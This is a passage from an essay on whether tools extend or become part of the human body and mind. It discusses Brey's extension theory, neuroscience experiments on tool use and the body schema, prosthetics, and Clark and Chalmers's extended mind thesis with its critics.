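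Five familiar tools come out as follows:

| Tool | Amplifying or complementary | Effect on the organ | Embodied or separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spade | Amplifying, since hands can dig | Enhances the hands and arms | Embodied for a practised digger |
| Telescope | Amplifying | Enhances the eye | Embodied |
| Car | Amplifying | Replaces the legs | Embodied for a practised driver |
| Ceiling lamp | Complementary | None, since no organ gives light | Separate |
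| Calculator | Amplifying | Enhances calculation, or replaces it | Embodied for a skilled user |

Several of these entries depend on how one describes the job. Brey says that a saw does not amplify the hand because hands cannot saw. But if the job is dividing wood, hands can do it by snapping a branch, and a saw does it better. The spade would count as complementary if the job were cutting a trench with clean edges.

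The calculator is difficult for another reason. Brey holds that the user and the machine perform the calculation together, because the user has to know which operations to carry out and in what order. That describes an engineer working through a long problem, but a shopper who types in two prices leaves all the arithmetic to the machine, so "replaces" seems the better word in her case.

The last column comes closest to the body claim. Brey writes that people experience embodied tools as "integral parts of our bodies", but this describes experience, which could be misleading. Researchers have tested whether using canes and rakes changes how the brain represents the arm. Brey treats the body as having a boundary. In a note, he sets prostheses aside because they replace original means instead of adding to them. He says that a prosthesis permanently attached to the body becomes inalienable, as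 a limb is, but he evidently does not think this has happened to the spade.

### The landlord's workers

Brey notes that his reasoning also applies to extensions that are not artefacts. A stick from the woods, an animal or another person can be an extension. He imagines a landlord who cannot work out how much rice it will take to plant his fields. The landlord hires an expert, whose calculation extends his mental abilities, and then hires planters, who extend his physical abilities.

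Brey also counts people as extensions of other people. He writes that before water mills came into wide use in the eleventh century, people who wanted labour done for them could rely only on animals and other people. The historian Lewis Mumford used the term "megamachine" for a whole system of people under an absolute ruler, who could set them to building pyramids or fighting wars. Brey regards this as perhaps the vastest extension that one human being can have. He also borrows an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour, in which a hotel owner who wants her front door kept shut could train the guests to close it, appoint a porter, or install a mechanical door closer. For her purposes, it does not matter whether the extension is human.

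If an extension of a person is anything that adds to what that person can get done, then being an extension cannot mean being part of the person. Rice planters extend their landlord in exactly the sense that his spade does, but they are not part of him. Nor is a porter part of the person who hires him, since he has a body of his own, goes home in the evening and can ask for higher wages.

Butler's coachman raised the same problem, but Butler was joking when he listed him among his employer's limbs. Brey rightly presents his workers as a straightforward consequence of the theory. He also counts a seat belt as serving the purposes of both the driver, whom it protects from injury, and the insurer, whom it protects from a claim. If serving someone's purposes made an object part of that person, the belt would be part of both the driver and an insurer in an office miles away.

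The theory could be limited to artefacts to keep the connection with the body. This would exclude the planters, but only because nobody designed them, and it would not show that the spade has a closer relation to the landlord than they do. A better proposal is to count only embodied tools as parts, since the landlord does not perceive the mud through his planters. But then a tool would count as a part because it is embodied, and the fact that it extends his means would add nothing. Even embodiment may not be enough, since an experienced rider may stop noticing her horse and attend only to the ground ahead, yet the horse is still a separate animal.

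The means claim is therefore true of nearly every tool, but it does not imply the body claim. Supporting the stronger body claim requires evidence about how a particular tool is connected to a particular body, which examples of what people can do with their tools do not provide.

### What distinguishes technology

The landlord's workers also create a problem for Brey's theory as an account of technology. If anything outside a person that helps her counts as an extension, the theory doesn't distinguish hammers from horses, employees or rocks. Brey answers that technical artefacts differ from the rest because somebody designed them to be extensions. But people also design paintings and toys for a purpose, and few would call them technology.

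Lawson (2008), in *An Ontology of Technology*, defines technology more narrowly, as the material objects involved in activity that harnesses their intrinsic powers to extend human capabilities. He notes that a photocopier copies because of how it is built, whereas a passport gets its holder across a border because of relations between states, officials and citizens, and its paper and plastic matter relatively little. Future archaeologists might argue over what a passport was for, but Lawson thinks they would understand an intact photocopier.

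Lawson separates tools from toys by asking what happens when someone takes them away. A child who has developed a skill by playing with a toy keeps the skill, whereas someone who loses a tool loses the capability, at least until she finds another. One awkward result is that training wheels would count as toys, because the child is meant to keep the ability to ride after they are removed. Lawson accepts that there will be borderline cases.

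This definition excludes the rice planters, who are not material artefacts. But it does not make tools parts of people, because losing a capability when something is taken away shows only that the person depended on it. If the planters go on strike, the landlord loses his capability to plant the fields too. Lawson also emphasizes that tools work only within networks. A telephone, for example, needs electricity, an exchange and other people with telephones. He adds that extending human capabilities transforms what it is to be human, which is a much larger claim than the definition and would need its own argument.

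### Separate things or one system

Asle Kiran and Peter-Paul Verbeek think that extension theorists misunderstand the relation between people and technology from the start. In their own account, Kiran and Verbeek (2010), in *Trusting our selves to technology*, argue that technologies help to constitute human subjectivity, and that every technological development puts at stake what it means to be human. Heersmink (2011), in *Defending Extension Theory*, sorts their criticism into five objections. They say that extension theorists:

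1. treat humans and technology as two separate things that merely interact;
2. miss the effect of technology on human existence;
3. treat tools as neutral instruments for goals people already have;
4. ignore what a tool hides while it reveals something else;
5. reduce trust in technology to reliance on it.

Heersmink rejects all but the fourth objection. He concedes that one because a telescope magnifies a small patch of the night sky and cuts off the rest, and he agrees that extension theorists have paid too little attention to such effects. He replies to the others that Kiran and Verbeek conflate theories that have little in common. In weaker versions, such as those of McLuhan, Gehlen and Brey, tools add to human abilities but remain distinct from humans. In stronger versions, such as those of Andy Clark and James Feibleman, a person and a tool can form a single system. The first objection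 therefore does not apply to the stronger theories. The charge of neutrality applies to neither kind, since McLuhan warned that people could end up serving their technologies, and Feibleman wrote in 1967 that a tool can help determine the goals people use it for.

Heersmink has the stronger argument here, but his reply also shows that the first objection does little to undermine the weaker theories. Two separate things can change each other profoundly. A good teacher may have a lasting effect on how a pupil thinks without being part of the pupil. Heersmink cites the psychologist Merlin Donald, who argued that writing and other external records changed the human cognitive architecture. If Donald is right, writing has influenced people enormously, but that doesn't settle whether a written page is ever part of anyone's mind.

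The stronger theories require more than influence. Feibleman argued that "from the point of view of function" the distinction between the body and its tools becomes arbitrary. The distinction still matters to a doctor treating a ditch digger's broken wrist, though it may be arbitrary to someone who only wants the ditch dug. Heersmink, however, also gives a reason that does not depend on anyone's point of view. He says that people can incorporate hammers, walking canes and glasses into the brain's body schema, which is a claim about the brain that researchers can test.

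## Whether the brain treats tools as parts of the body

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty made the example of the blind man's cane famous in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945). He wrote that the cane is no longer an object for a practised user, who can feel at its tip. The psychologist William James had earlier remarked, in a passage quoted in *Precise tactile localization on tools in two dimensions*, that a surgeon seems to perceive "the end of his knife" directly.

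Heersmink would say this happens because the brain has incorporated the cane into the body schema, but the experience alone doesn't establish that. A fluent reader follows the story and hardly notices the letters, yet nobody thinks the letters have become part of her body. The modest version of the body claim requires the brain to represent the cane the way it represents an arm, and researchers have looked for signs of this in two places.

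The body schema keeps track of the body's position and size. It guides movement, mostly without awareness, and lets a person scratch her ear in the dark. *Emergence of sense of body ownership but not agency* distinguishes it from the body image, which is how people consciously perceive their bodies. Peripersonal space is the space within reach. In 1911, the neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes suggested that the brain's model of the body could include any object that matters for our movements, according to *Against cortical reorganisation*. Researchers did not test this by recording from neurons until decades later.

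### Rakes and the space within reach

In *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones* (1996), Iriki, Tanaka and Iwamura trained macaques to pull in distant food with a rake, then recorded from single neurons in a part of the brain where signals from the skin and the eyes converge. Some of these neurons fire both when something touches the hand and when the monkey sees something near the hand. The area in which a visible object makes a neuron fire is called its visual receptive field, and for these neurons it moves with the hand.

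Training the monkeys to use the rake took two weeks, but Maravita and Iriki report in *Tools for the body (schema)*, a 2004 review, that the neurons changed after only five minutes of raking. Some that had responded to objects near the hand now also responded to objects along the whole length of the rake. Others that had covered the space within reach of the arm now covered the space within reach of the rake. Nothing changed if the monkey merely held the rake. The expansion faded once the monkey went back to picking up food by hand, according to *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture*.

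In this experiment, an "extended arm" means that certain neurons respond to things near the rake as they previously did to things near the hand. But these neurons might only be tracking what the monkey can reach. The rake extends the monkey's reach, so their receptive fields would expand even if the brain represented the rake only as a tool. The review *The Embodiment of Objects* treats peripersonal space and the body schema as distinct, each requiring its own evidence.

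A later experiment makes the literal reading harder to accept. In *Self-images in the video monitor coded by monkey intraparietal neurons* (2001), Iriki, Tanaka and colleagues hid the table from their monkeys, which had to find the food by watching their hands on a screen. Of 227 neurons that covered the space around the hand, 62 now responded when an object approached the picture of the hand. When the experimenters enlarged the picture, the receptive fields of the neurons they tested grew with it. When they erased everything on the screen except a bright spot at the tip of the rake, receptive fields formed around the spot. Iriki and colleagues concluded that the monkeys saw the image as a part or an extension of themselves. But if such receptive fields showed what belongs to a body, a monkey's body could include a dot of light. It seems more likely that these neurons track where the hand's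 movements take effect.

People with brain damage provide some evidence about humans. Maravita and Iriki describe a patient, P.P., who neglected one side of the space close to her. When asked to mark the middle of a nearby line, she put the mark too far to the right. She didn't make this error when she used a laser pointer on lines beyond her reach, but she did when she used a long stick on those lines. Her brain apparently treated distant space as near when she could reach it with the stick. But a second patient did worse with a stick than with a laser pointer at both distances, so reaching for the line may have mattered more than how far away it was.

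Most experiments with healthy people test how much a flash of light interferes with locating a touch. A participant holds a tool in each hand, feels a buzz on the thumb or index finger, and reports where it was while ignoring the light. A light in a conflicting position makes this harder, especially if it is near the hand. If using a tool stretches peripersonal space, lights anywhere along the tool should start to interfere as lights near the hand do. Holmes, Calvert and Spence (2004), in *Extending or projecting peripersonal space with tools?*, found this effect only at the two ends of the tool.

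Nicholas Holmes, the first of these researchers, later re-analysed data from seven experiments of this kind, one of them unpublished. He again found that tool use does not literally extend peripersonal space. But the effects were small, the experiments had too few participants to detect them reliably, and he came to doubt that the task could settle the question. His re-analysis therefore weakens the case for stretching but does not rule it out. *Tool use moves the peri-personal space from the hand to the tip* favours another possibility he had listed, that the space around the hand moves to the working end of the tool. This would also fit a much simpler explanation, that people attend to the end of the tool because they are working there.

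### The arm after the grabber

Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues tested the body schema more directly in *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema* (2009). They reasoned that if using a tool changes the brain's estimate of the arm, people should move differently afterwards when empty-handed. They put infrared markers on participants' hands and recorded them reaching for a block 35 centimetres away, before and after they used a 40-centimetre mechanical grabber.

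After using the grabber, the 14 participants took longer to reach the block, and their hands had a lower top speed and reached it later. The way they closed their fingers on the block did not change. Their pointing movements changed in much the same way as their reaching, although they had never pointed with the grabber. A second group of 18 gave similar results. A third group of 17 trained with a wrist weight as heavy as the grabber and showed no change, so tired arms are unlikely to explain the results.

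In Dolgin's *Tool use alters brain's map of body*, a news report on the experiment, the neurobiologist Michael Arbib objected that the slower reaching might reflect clumsiness rather than a sense of having a longer arm. People who have just finished an awkward task, he said, move less confidently and so more slowly. But the participants were as accurate as before, and Martel, Cardinali and colleagues (2016) report in *Tool-use* that people with naturally long arms also reach with later and lower peaks of speed.

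In a fourth experiment, 12 blindfolded people pointed with the left hand to the places where an experimenter touched the right arm. After using the grabber, they placed the elbow and the middle fingertip farther apart. Arbib suggested that their sense of the surrounding space had changed rather than their sense of the arm. Cardinali replied that the participants had kept the arm bent during the test, a posture they had never used with the grabber. Canzoneri, Ubaldi and colleagues (2013) obtained a similar result in *Tool-use reshapes the boundaries of body and peripersonal space representations*. After using a tool one metre long, people perceived their forearms as longer and narrower.

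Together, these results are good evidence that using a long tool temporarily changes the body schema. In the grabber experiments, the change lasted for at least the 10 to 15 minutes of testing. It does not seem to affect what users consciously believe. As Cardinali told Dolgin, they don't think, "Oh my god, my arm is longer". The change also seems to depend on proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. *Proprioception Is Necessary for Body Schema Plasticity* (Cardinali, Brozzoli and colleagues, 2016) bases this conclusion on a patient who had lost that sense in the right arm.

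The "extended arm" in these experiments is the participant's own arm, which the researchers measured after taking the grabber away. They showed that the brain had revised its estimate of the arm's length, but not that it had represented the grabber as part of the arm. The brain may have treated arm and grabber as one long limb and kept the longer estimate after the grabber was gone. But things that were never part of the body can also cause after-effects. For example, a sailor may sway for an hour after stepping ashore because his sense of balance has adjusted to the ship.

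### Touch along a rod

Rakes and grabbers don't explain the blind person's cane very well, because the cane is striking for what its user feels. In experiments published in 2018, the neuroscientist Luke Miller and his colleagues had groups of ten or twenty people hold a wooden rod and judge where along its length an object had touched it. Participants were accurate along the whole rod, though they could only have guessed if they had felt every contact at the tip, as James's examples might suggest. Miller reports that people can do this even with a tool six metres long.

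People can tell where an object has touched a rod they are holding because the rod vibrates differently depending on where it is hit. The vibrations travel to the hand, where receptors in the skin respond within thousandths of a second. Miller and his colleagues simulated these receptors on a computer, and the timing of the simulated signals predicted where participants would say the contact had been.

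A follow-up, *Somatosensory Cortex Efficiently Processes Touch Located Beyond the Body*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people located touches on a rod and on the arm. The brain went through similar stages in both cases, and the researchers inferred that it locates touch on the rod by reusing processes it uses for the limbs. This is probably the best evidence for the modest body claim, because it compares the tool with the arm directly, while the person is holding the tool. "Extended arm" here means the rod does a job that skin does, and the brain handles the results in a similar way.

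But an object can have this role without being part of the body. A rat's whisker is part of its body but has no nerves along its shaft, and the rat locates objects from the vibrations that reach the base. A spider can also locate prey from the vibrations of its web, though few people would call the web part of the spider. Sensing objects through vibrations therefore doesn't show whether a cane is more like the whisker or the web.

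### Artificial hands

A prosthetic hand should be the most favourable case for the claim that the brain treats tools as parts of the body. It replaces a body part, often looks like one, and some people wear theirs for more than eight hours a day. In *Is an artificial limb embodied as a hand?*, Maimon-Mor and Makin (2020) scanned the brains of 32 people who were missing a hand, whose prosthesis use ranged from none to all day, and 24 people with two hands. During the scans, participants looked at pictures of hands, tools, cosmetic prostheses that resemble hands, and working prostheses such as hooks.

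The scans covered a region of visual cortex that responds strongly to bodies. Maimon-Mor and Makin compared the patterns of activity that the pictures produced there, taking similar patterns as a sign that the brain represented two objects similarly. If users' brains represented prostheses as hands, the patterns for prostheses should have been closer to those for hands than in the two-handed group, and if they represented prostheses as tools, closer to those for tools.

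The brains of two-handed people grouped cosmetic prostheses with hands, and hooks with tools, much as one would expect from their appearance. The brains of prosthesis users grouped the two kinds of prosthesis together, apart from both hands and tools, and this grouping was stronger in people who used a prosthesis more. Users' own prostheses were also less like hands to them than similar-looking ones were to two-handed people, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the brain treated a prosthesis as part of the body.

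Tamar Makin later found the same pattern in London street cleaners who were expert in using litter-picking tools. In Scientific American's *To the Brain, a Tool Is Just a Tool*, she compares them to birdwatchers, whose brains develop finer representations of birds without coming to treat birds as body parts. She also accepts that the scans covered only one area. An area that sorts objects by sight might well distinguish a hook from a hand while the areas that plan movement handle the two similarly. Her results therefore do not contradict Cardinali's or Miller's, which concern movement and touch, but they do count against any general claim that the brain treats a familiar tool as a limb.

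Makin also reports that people who use a prosthesis more often are more likely to say it feels like part of their body, even though the scans show their brains treating it less like a hand. How a device feels to its user is therefore a poor guide to how this part of the brain represents it.

### An extra thumb and longer fingers

Some devices add to a healthy body instead of replacing part of it. The Third Thumb is a 3D-printed robotic thumb that sits beside the little finger, opposite the natural thumb. The wearer moves it by pressing on sensors under the big toes. In *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural hand representation* (Kieliba, Clode and colleagues, 2021), 20 people trained with the thumb for five days and used it for about three hours a day, while 11 others wore a version that did not move.

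Twenty people who trained with a robotic thumb soon learned to use one hand for tasks that usually take two. They could touch the robotic thumb to their own fingertips while blindfolded, and they could build a tower of wooden blocks just as well while doing sums. They also reported a stronger sense that the thumb was part of their body. Brain scans before and after the training showed that the activity patterns for the natural fingers of the hand with the robotic thumb had become less distinct from one another.

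The experiment could not show whether the brain represented the robotic thumb as a finger, because for safety reasons nobody could wear it in the scanner. The scans showed instead that the brain's patterns for the fingers of the hand that had worked alongside it had become less distinct. Kieliba and colleagues compare this with the piano, since trained pianists also have less distinct finger patterns, and learning the piano does not make it a body part. The change was mild, and although the control group showed none, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In 12 users scanned again 7 to 10 days later, the change seemed to have at least partly faded.

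Radziun and colleagues, in *Dynamics of sensorimotor plasticity during spatial finger augmentation* (2026), avoided one of these problems by testing people while they wore the device. Eighteen participants put on rigid extensions that made each finger 10 centimetres longer. With the hand hidden under a touchscreen, they indicated where they felt various points on the index finger and its extension to be. The order of events was as follows:

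1. When they first put the extensions on, they judged the real finger to be about 16 percent shorter than before, though in one of the two sessions this was clear only after the researchers left out one unusual participant.
2. After 30 to 45 minutes of sorting and stacking small objects, the real finger seemed to have stretched by about 18 percent and the artificial one by about 15 percent. The same people showed no such stretch after training with extensions of only 1.4 centimetres.
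3. Once the extensions were off, they judged the real finger to be about 25 percent longer than at the start.

The second result comes close to showing that the brain treats tools as parts of the body, because the real and artificial parts stretched together and kept their proportions, as if the brain had a single estimate for both. The third is less informative than it looks, because participants showed almost as large an after-effect in the session where they trained with the short extensions. The after-effect therefore probably came from wearing the long extensions during the tests rather than from learning to use them.

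### How stable the body map is

If the brain adopted new limbs easily, it might also drop lost ones easily. Textbooks long taught that after an amputation, neighbouring parts of the brain's body map take over the area that had served the missing hand. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025), a study led by Makin, tested this by scanning three adults before they had an arm amputated and for up to five years afterwards.

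Three people moved their fingers in a brain scanner before amputation, and afterwards moved the phantom fingers they could still feel. The brain's maps of the hand and lips stayed the same, and the lip map did not spread into the hand's area. "The representation of the hand persists," Makin told The Transmitter, in *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation*. The sample is small, but comparing each person with their own earlier scans is a much stronger test than comparing amputees with other people.

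Using a grabber for a few minutes can change how long a person judges their arm to be, but the change may disappear the same day, while the brain keeps its map of a hand for years after the hand is lost. These findings are compatible, because the brain can adjust its estimate of a limb's size and position without changing which limbs it has a map for. But they suggest that the brain treats tools and hands quite differently.

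Phantom limbs also make it hard to infer the stronger body claim from the modest one. An amputee's brain represents a hand that is not there, but that hand is not part of her body. So even if a brain represented a cane exactly as it represents an arm, the cane would not necessarily be part of the body. Deciding that would require a standard for what makes something a body part, which brain scans cannot supply.

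### Extending and incorporating

In 2009, the philosopher Helena De Preester and the psychologist Manos Tsakiris distinguished between extending the body and incorporating an object into it, which makes sense of much of this evidence. A tool extends the body if it adds to what the body can do or sense. An object is incorporated only if the person comes to feel it as part of her own body, which they argue requires it to fit a model of what a human body is like. They use "incorporation" more narrowly than Cardinali or Heersmink do, since they don't consider a change in the body schema enough.

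Their contrast case is the rubber hand illusion. An experimenter hides a participant's real hand and places a rubber hand in front of her, in a position her own could occupy. The experimenter then strokes both hands with brushes at the same time, and after a while many participants feel that the rubber hand is theirs. The illusion does not work with a plain wooden stick in place of the rubber hand, as one would expect if the object has to fit a model of the body.

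People can feel that a rubber hand is theirs even though they cannot use it, and a grabber can be useful without feeling like a hand. *Tool Embodiment* points out that the effects on movement differ too. People under the rubber hand illusion feel that their real hand is closer to the rubber one than it is, but they still reach accurately with the real hand. Using a tool changes how people reach but has little effect on how they consciously perceive their arm. So what people feel to be part of their body can change without changing how the brain guides movement, and vice versa.

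The distinction is less clear for some other objects. In *The Illusion of Owning a Third Arm*, Guterstam, Petkova and Ehrsson (2011) placed a rubber right hand beside a visible real one, and participants felt that they had two right hands. When the experimenters threatened either hand, the participants' skin conductance changed, a sign of stress. If the brain has a model of the body, that model must allow the number of arms to vary. Users of the Third Thumb reported a growing sense of ownership over a device that also did useful work, so a single object can extend the body and, to some degree, be incorporated in the narrow sense.

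A person can feel that an object is part of their body when it is not. A participant in the rubber hand illusion may flinch when someone threatens the rubber hand, even though a blow to it would not injure them.

### Which tools could qualify

The evidence supports a limited version of the claim that the brain treats tools as parts of the body. It is strongest for rigid objects that a person holds or wears and moves with her own limbs while getting immediate feedback through her skin and muscles, such as canes, rods, grabbers and finger extensions. During use and for some minutes afterwards, her brain adjusts its estimate of the limb that moves the object, and it may locate touches on the object much as it locates touches on the skin. But the brain does not treat the tool as a limb in every respect, and even years of using a prosthetic hand do not necessarily make the brain treat it more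 like a limb.

The cyclist with ten years' practice is harder to judge. Her bicycle moves with her and she feels the road through the frame, so her brain might treat it somewhat like a cane, but nobody in these experiments rode a bicycle. The same goes for cars. Merleau-Ponty observed that an experienced driver can tell whether the car will fit through a gap without having to compare their widths, and *Against cortical reorganisation* describes the popular idea that a driver feels the space around her body expand to include the car. But a good sense of the car's width would explain the driver's success even if her body schema had not changed.

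Butler's railway train, which he called a foot that five hundred people could own at once, meets almost none of the conditions for the brain to treat a tool as part of the body. A passenger does not steer it and gets no feedback that depends on her own movements. The monkeys that only held a rake showed no change in their neurons, and a passenger does even less with a train.

The brain is even less likely to treat a power station as part of the body. Someone who switches on a kettle moves only the switch, and her brain has no information from which to estimate the turbines' size or position. An engineer in the control room knows far more about the turbines, but she learns it by reading dials. The turbines also don't copy anyone's movements. A robot arm that copied its operator's movements might qualify even from miles away, because the monkeys' neurons followed a hand on a screen as long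 as the picture moved with the real hand and without delay.

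## Whether the mind can include notebooks, phones and other objects

Butler said a man's memory was in his pocket-book, but he gave no argument for it. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in a short essay for the journal *Analysis* that some objects outside the skull are literally parts of a person's mind. Philosophers now call this claim, the mind claim, the extended mind thesis. Experiments with canes and grabbers have little bearing on it, because a notebook could hold someone's beliefs even if her brain never treated it as a limb.

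### From Tetris to Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers start with Tetris, a video game in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. A player can imagine a shape turning or press a button that turns it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated in 1994 that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds to imagine but only about 300 to make with the button, including the time spent choosing the button. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to move it into place.

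Now suppose a player has a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the game does. Clark and Chalmers think that using the implant would be thinking, just as imagining the shape is. The implant performs the same computation as the game, and the only obvious difference is that it is inside the skull. Anyone who treats that difference as decisive has assumed that the mind ends at the skull, which is the point in dispute. From this they draw the parity principle: when part of the world does a job that we would readily count as thinking if it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the thinking.

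One could object that a calculator under the scalp is still just a calculator. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the thesis, Clark admits that the implant is hard to classify, so he adds the case of a Martian whose brain naturally contains the same equipment. He expects everyone to agree that the Martian rotates shapes in its mind. Most people probably would, but perhaps only because the equipment is natural, which on his view should make no difference.

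Clark and Chalmers argue that beliefs, which a person can hold for years without using, can lie outside the head, just as mental activities like turning a shape can. They imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too.

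Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry did for him what a stored memory did for her. The entry was there whenever he needed it, and together with his wish to see the exhibition, it explains why he walked to 53rd Street. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have gone there instead, even if his brain had been identical.

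This argument relies on functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of what it does. Functionalists think of beliefs the way we think of clocks, which can run on springs or quartz as long as they keep time in the right way. On this view, writing in a notebook could be a belief if it did what a belief does.

The most common objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the street when he reads it. Clark replies that one could just as well say that Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. Nobody describes her that way, because she uses her memory without thinking about it, and Otto is so used to his notebook that he does the same. Menary (2010), in *The Extended Mind*, rejects this reply because Otto has to remember that the address is in the notebook, while people don't normally have to remember that they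 remember something.

Menary also discusses the philosopher John Preston's objection that people can usually say what they believe without having to find out, while Otto cannot say what is in his notebook until he has looked. Menary answers that many people consult their own notes before saying what they think. That is true, but someone who rereads an old diary may be surprised by what she once thought, and then the diary seems to record a belief she no longer has. Whether these differences between Otto and Inga matter depends on how much of what human memory does is essential to having a belief, and functionalism alone does not settle that.

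### Testing a phone, a library and a spouse

Clark and Chalmers did not think that every written record is part of somebody's mind. They pointed to four features of Otto's notebook:

1. It is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can easily get the information in it.
3. He automatically trusts what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

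Clark and Chalmers had doubts about the fourth condition, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing, and Clark later listed only the first three. But dropping it has the odd result that a prankster could give Otto a new belief by forging an entry in his notebook, even before Otto read it.

The woman who cycles to work keeps phone numbers and appointments on her phone. If she entered them herself, always has the phone with her and never double-checks them, these entries meet all four conditions about as well as Otto's notes do. Most of what she could look up online does not meet all four, because she has never endorsed pages she hasn't read. Clark excludes mobile access to Google because people don't automatically trust what they find there.

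Phones also differ from notebooks in where the information is stored. Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, points out that Otto carries his information with him, while a phone often fetches it from elsewhere. If the woman keeps her calendar online and loses her signal, she can't check her appointments even though she has her phone. When she has a connection, she can open the same calendar on a laptop, so no single device has to be a constant in her life. Smart concludes that access to the information is what matters. If so, the part of her mind outside her head might be a file on a company's server, and her phone would only be the way to reach it.

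On Clark's view, a library is more clearly not part of the mind. He excludes even a book in his own home library. To use it, he has to be at home, find the right page, and perhaps read it for the first time. Smart quotes Clark's earlier remark that paying for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and keeping it in the garage would not make him know everything in it.

Clark and Chalmers allow that a spouse could qualify as part of a person's mind. They cite a 1995 newspaper article about the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names. His wife Nell, who rarely forgot them, told him who people were at the 36 consecutive Final Fours, the last rounds of the American college championship, that they attended together. She was there, she could answer at once, and he presumably trusted her. She met the fourth condition only for people whose names he had once known.

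But Nell Wooden could have grown tired of helping, or given him a wrong name as a joke. Like the landlord's rice planters, she had aims of her own, and none of the four conditions covers that. Her memory of a face would also have been part of two minds at once. Clark would not object, because he thinks it just happens to be true that nobody else can use our memories. Even so, he expects other people to meet the conditions only rarely, since we usually question what they tell us.

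The philosopher Kim Sterelny sees a similar problem with notebooks. Other people may tamper with them, so a sensible person checks what she reads there in a way that she does not check signals within her own brain. Clark replies that people often don't check. Viewers of a film clip, for example, can miss large changes to a scene while attending to something else. On his account, an object is a better candidate for being part of someone's mind if she has stopped questioning it, but this also makes it an ideal means of deceiving her.

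### Outside parts that do not resemble the brain

Human memories blend together and change with a person's mood and later learning, whereas a note stays as she wrote it. Clark argues that this difference doesn't matter as long as the information plays the same role once someone retrieves it. An experimenter might make Otto misremember the colour of a car in an accident, but could not change a written note in the same way. Whether he relied on his memory or the note, Otto would answer questions according to what he retrieved.

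Sutton, in *Exograms and Interdisciplinarity*, treats the differences between outside objects and the brain as an advantage. He calls arguments from parity the first wave of extended mind theory, and prefers a second wave based on complementarity. In this version, an outside object can be part of someone's thinking because it does something that their brain does badly. A notebook that does roughly the same job as a healthy memory is a special case.

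Long multiplication is a more typical example. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) uses 854 × 362, which few people can work out in their heads. With pen and paper, someone can multiply 854 by 2, by 60 and by 300, write down 1,708, 51,240 and 256,200, and add them to get 309,148. Her brain multiplies and adds small numbers, and the page stores the results she would otherwise forget. What she has already written determines her next step, which in turn changes what is on the page.

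Menary (2007) argues in *Cognitive Integration* that handling written symbols in this way is itself part of thinking. He is more cautious about objects that only influence thought. If a diary only jogs someone's memory, he sees no need to count it as part of her memory. For it to count, he requires that the diary and her brain work together to guide what she does.

Sutton takes a larger example from Evelyn Tribble's study of Shakespeare's theatre. Between 1594 and 1597, the leading actor Edward Alleyn had to master about 71 roles, 52 or 53 of them new. Actors did not receive the full text of a play, only scripts with minimal cues. Documents called plots, which probably hung on a wall, listed the entrances but not the exits. To explain how the actors managed, Tribble looks at the whole arrangement, including the stage, the plots, the structure of the plays and the training of apprentices.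 Her account is a good reason not to look for the whole performance in one actor's head, but it doesn't show that the stage was part of Alleyn's mind. It would also be hard to say why the stage was part of his mind rather than another actor's.

In theories of distributed cognition, which study groups and their equipment as single systems, a system need not have a centre. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* (Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues, 2018) explains that the extended mind, by contrast, has a person at its centre. Clark agrees that cognition remains centred on the organism even when it extends beyond it, and he holds that the brain is still its most active part. Otto's brain uses the notebook, which does nothing on its own.

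Clark nevertheless writes in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), which Sutton quotes, that it is human nature "to annex, exploit and incorporate nonbiological stuff deep into our mental profiles". Human brains remain flexible, and children grow up surrounded by words, books and devices, so their brains develop to rely on these things. In that sense, he says, people are cyborgs by nature.

Even if human brains are built to use tools, the tools need not become parts of minds. Clark and Chalmers compare people and language to a fish that swims efficiently by using swirls in the water, some of which it makes with its tail. They call the fish and the swirls together a single swimming machine. But evolution can adapt an animal to use something that is not part of it, as the fish uses the swirls.

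### Coupling and constitution

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke at Clark's expense: the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse extended mind theorists of confusing coupling, which is steady causal interaction, with constitution, which is one thing being part of another. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle but are not part of it. Similarly, Otto could rely on his notebook every day without the notebook being part of his memory.

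In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark answers that he never meant to say that a pencil thinks. A single neuron does not think either, but it can be part of a system that does. Menary makes the same point with an artificial neural network, a program built from layers of simple units. The input layer is coupled to the next layer but is not part of it, and both layers are parts of the network.

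This is a fair reply to the joke, but it doesn't solve the more serious problem. The nerve cells and the muscle also form a larger system, which moves an arm, but nobody thinks that system is a mind. Clark has suggested that close coupling shows whose system a part belongs to. In a blog post, *Notes on Clark's Review 4* (2010), Aizawa replies that you can't infer what kind of thing something is from whose it is. A woman's liver is hers and constantly affects her brain, but it does none of her thinking.

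Adams and Aizawa therefore want a way to distinguish thinking from everything else, which they call a mark of the cognitive. They mainly propose that thinking must involve representations whose meaning does not derive from social convention. The written word "museum" has its meaning because English speakers use it that way, while a thought about a museum supposedly needs no such agreement. The writing in Otto's notebook has meaning only by convention.

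Clark objects that someone can solve a problem by imagining overlapping circles that stand for groups of things, where convention determines what the overlap means. Adams and Aizawa reply that convention explains what the circles mean on paper, but not what makes a mental image represent the circles. They also clarify that they require only some part of a thought, not every part, to have non-conventional meaning.

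This makes their condition weaker than it first appears. When Otto looks up the address, the process includes his brain, so it involves representations of the required kind. The condition is a stronger objection to the claim that he already has a belief about the address while the notebook is shut, because the notebook's contents have meaning only by convention.

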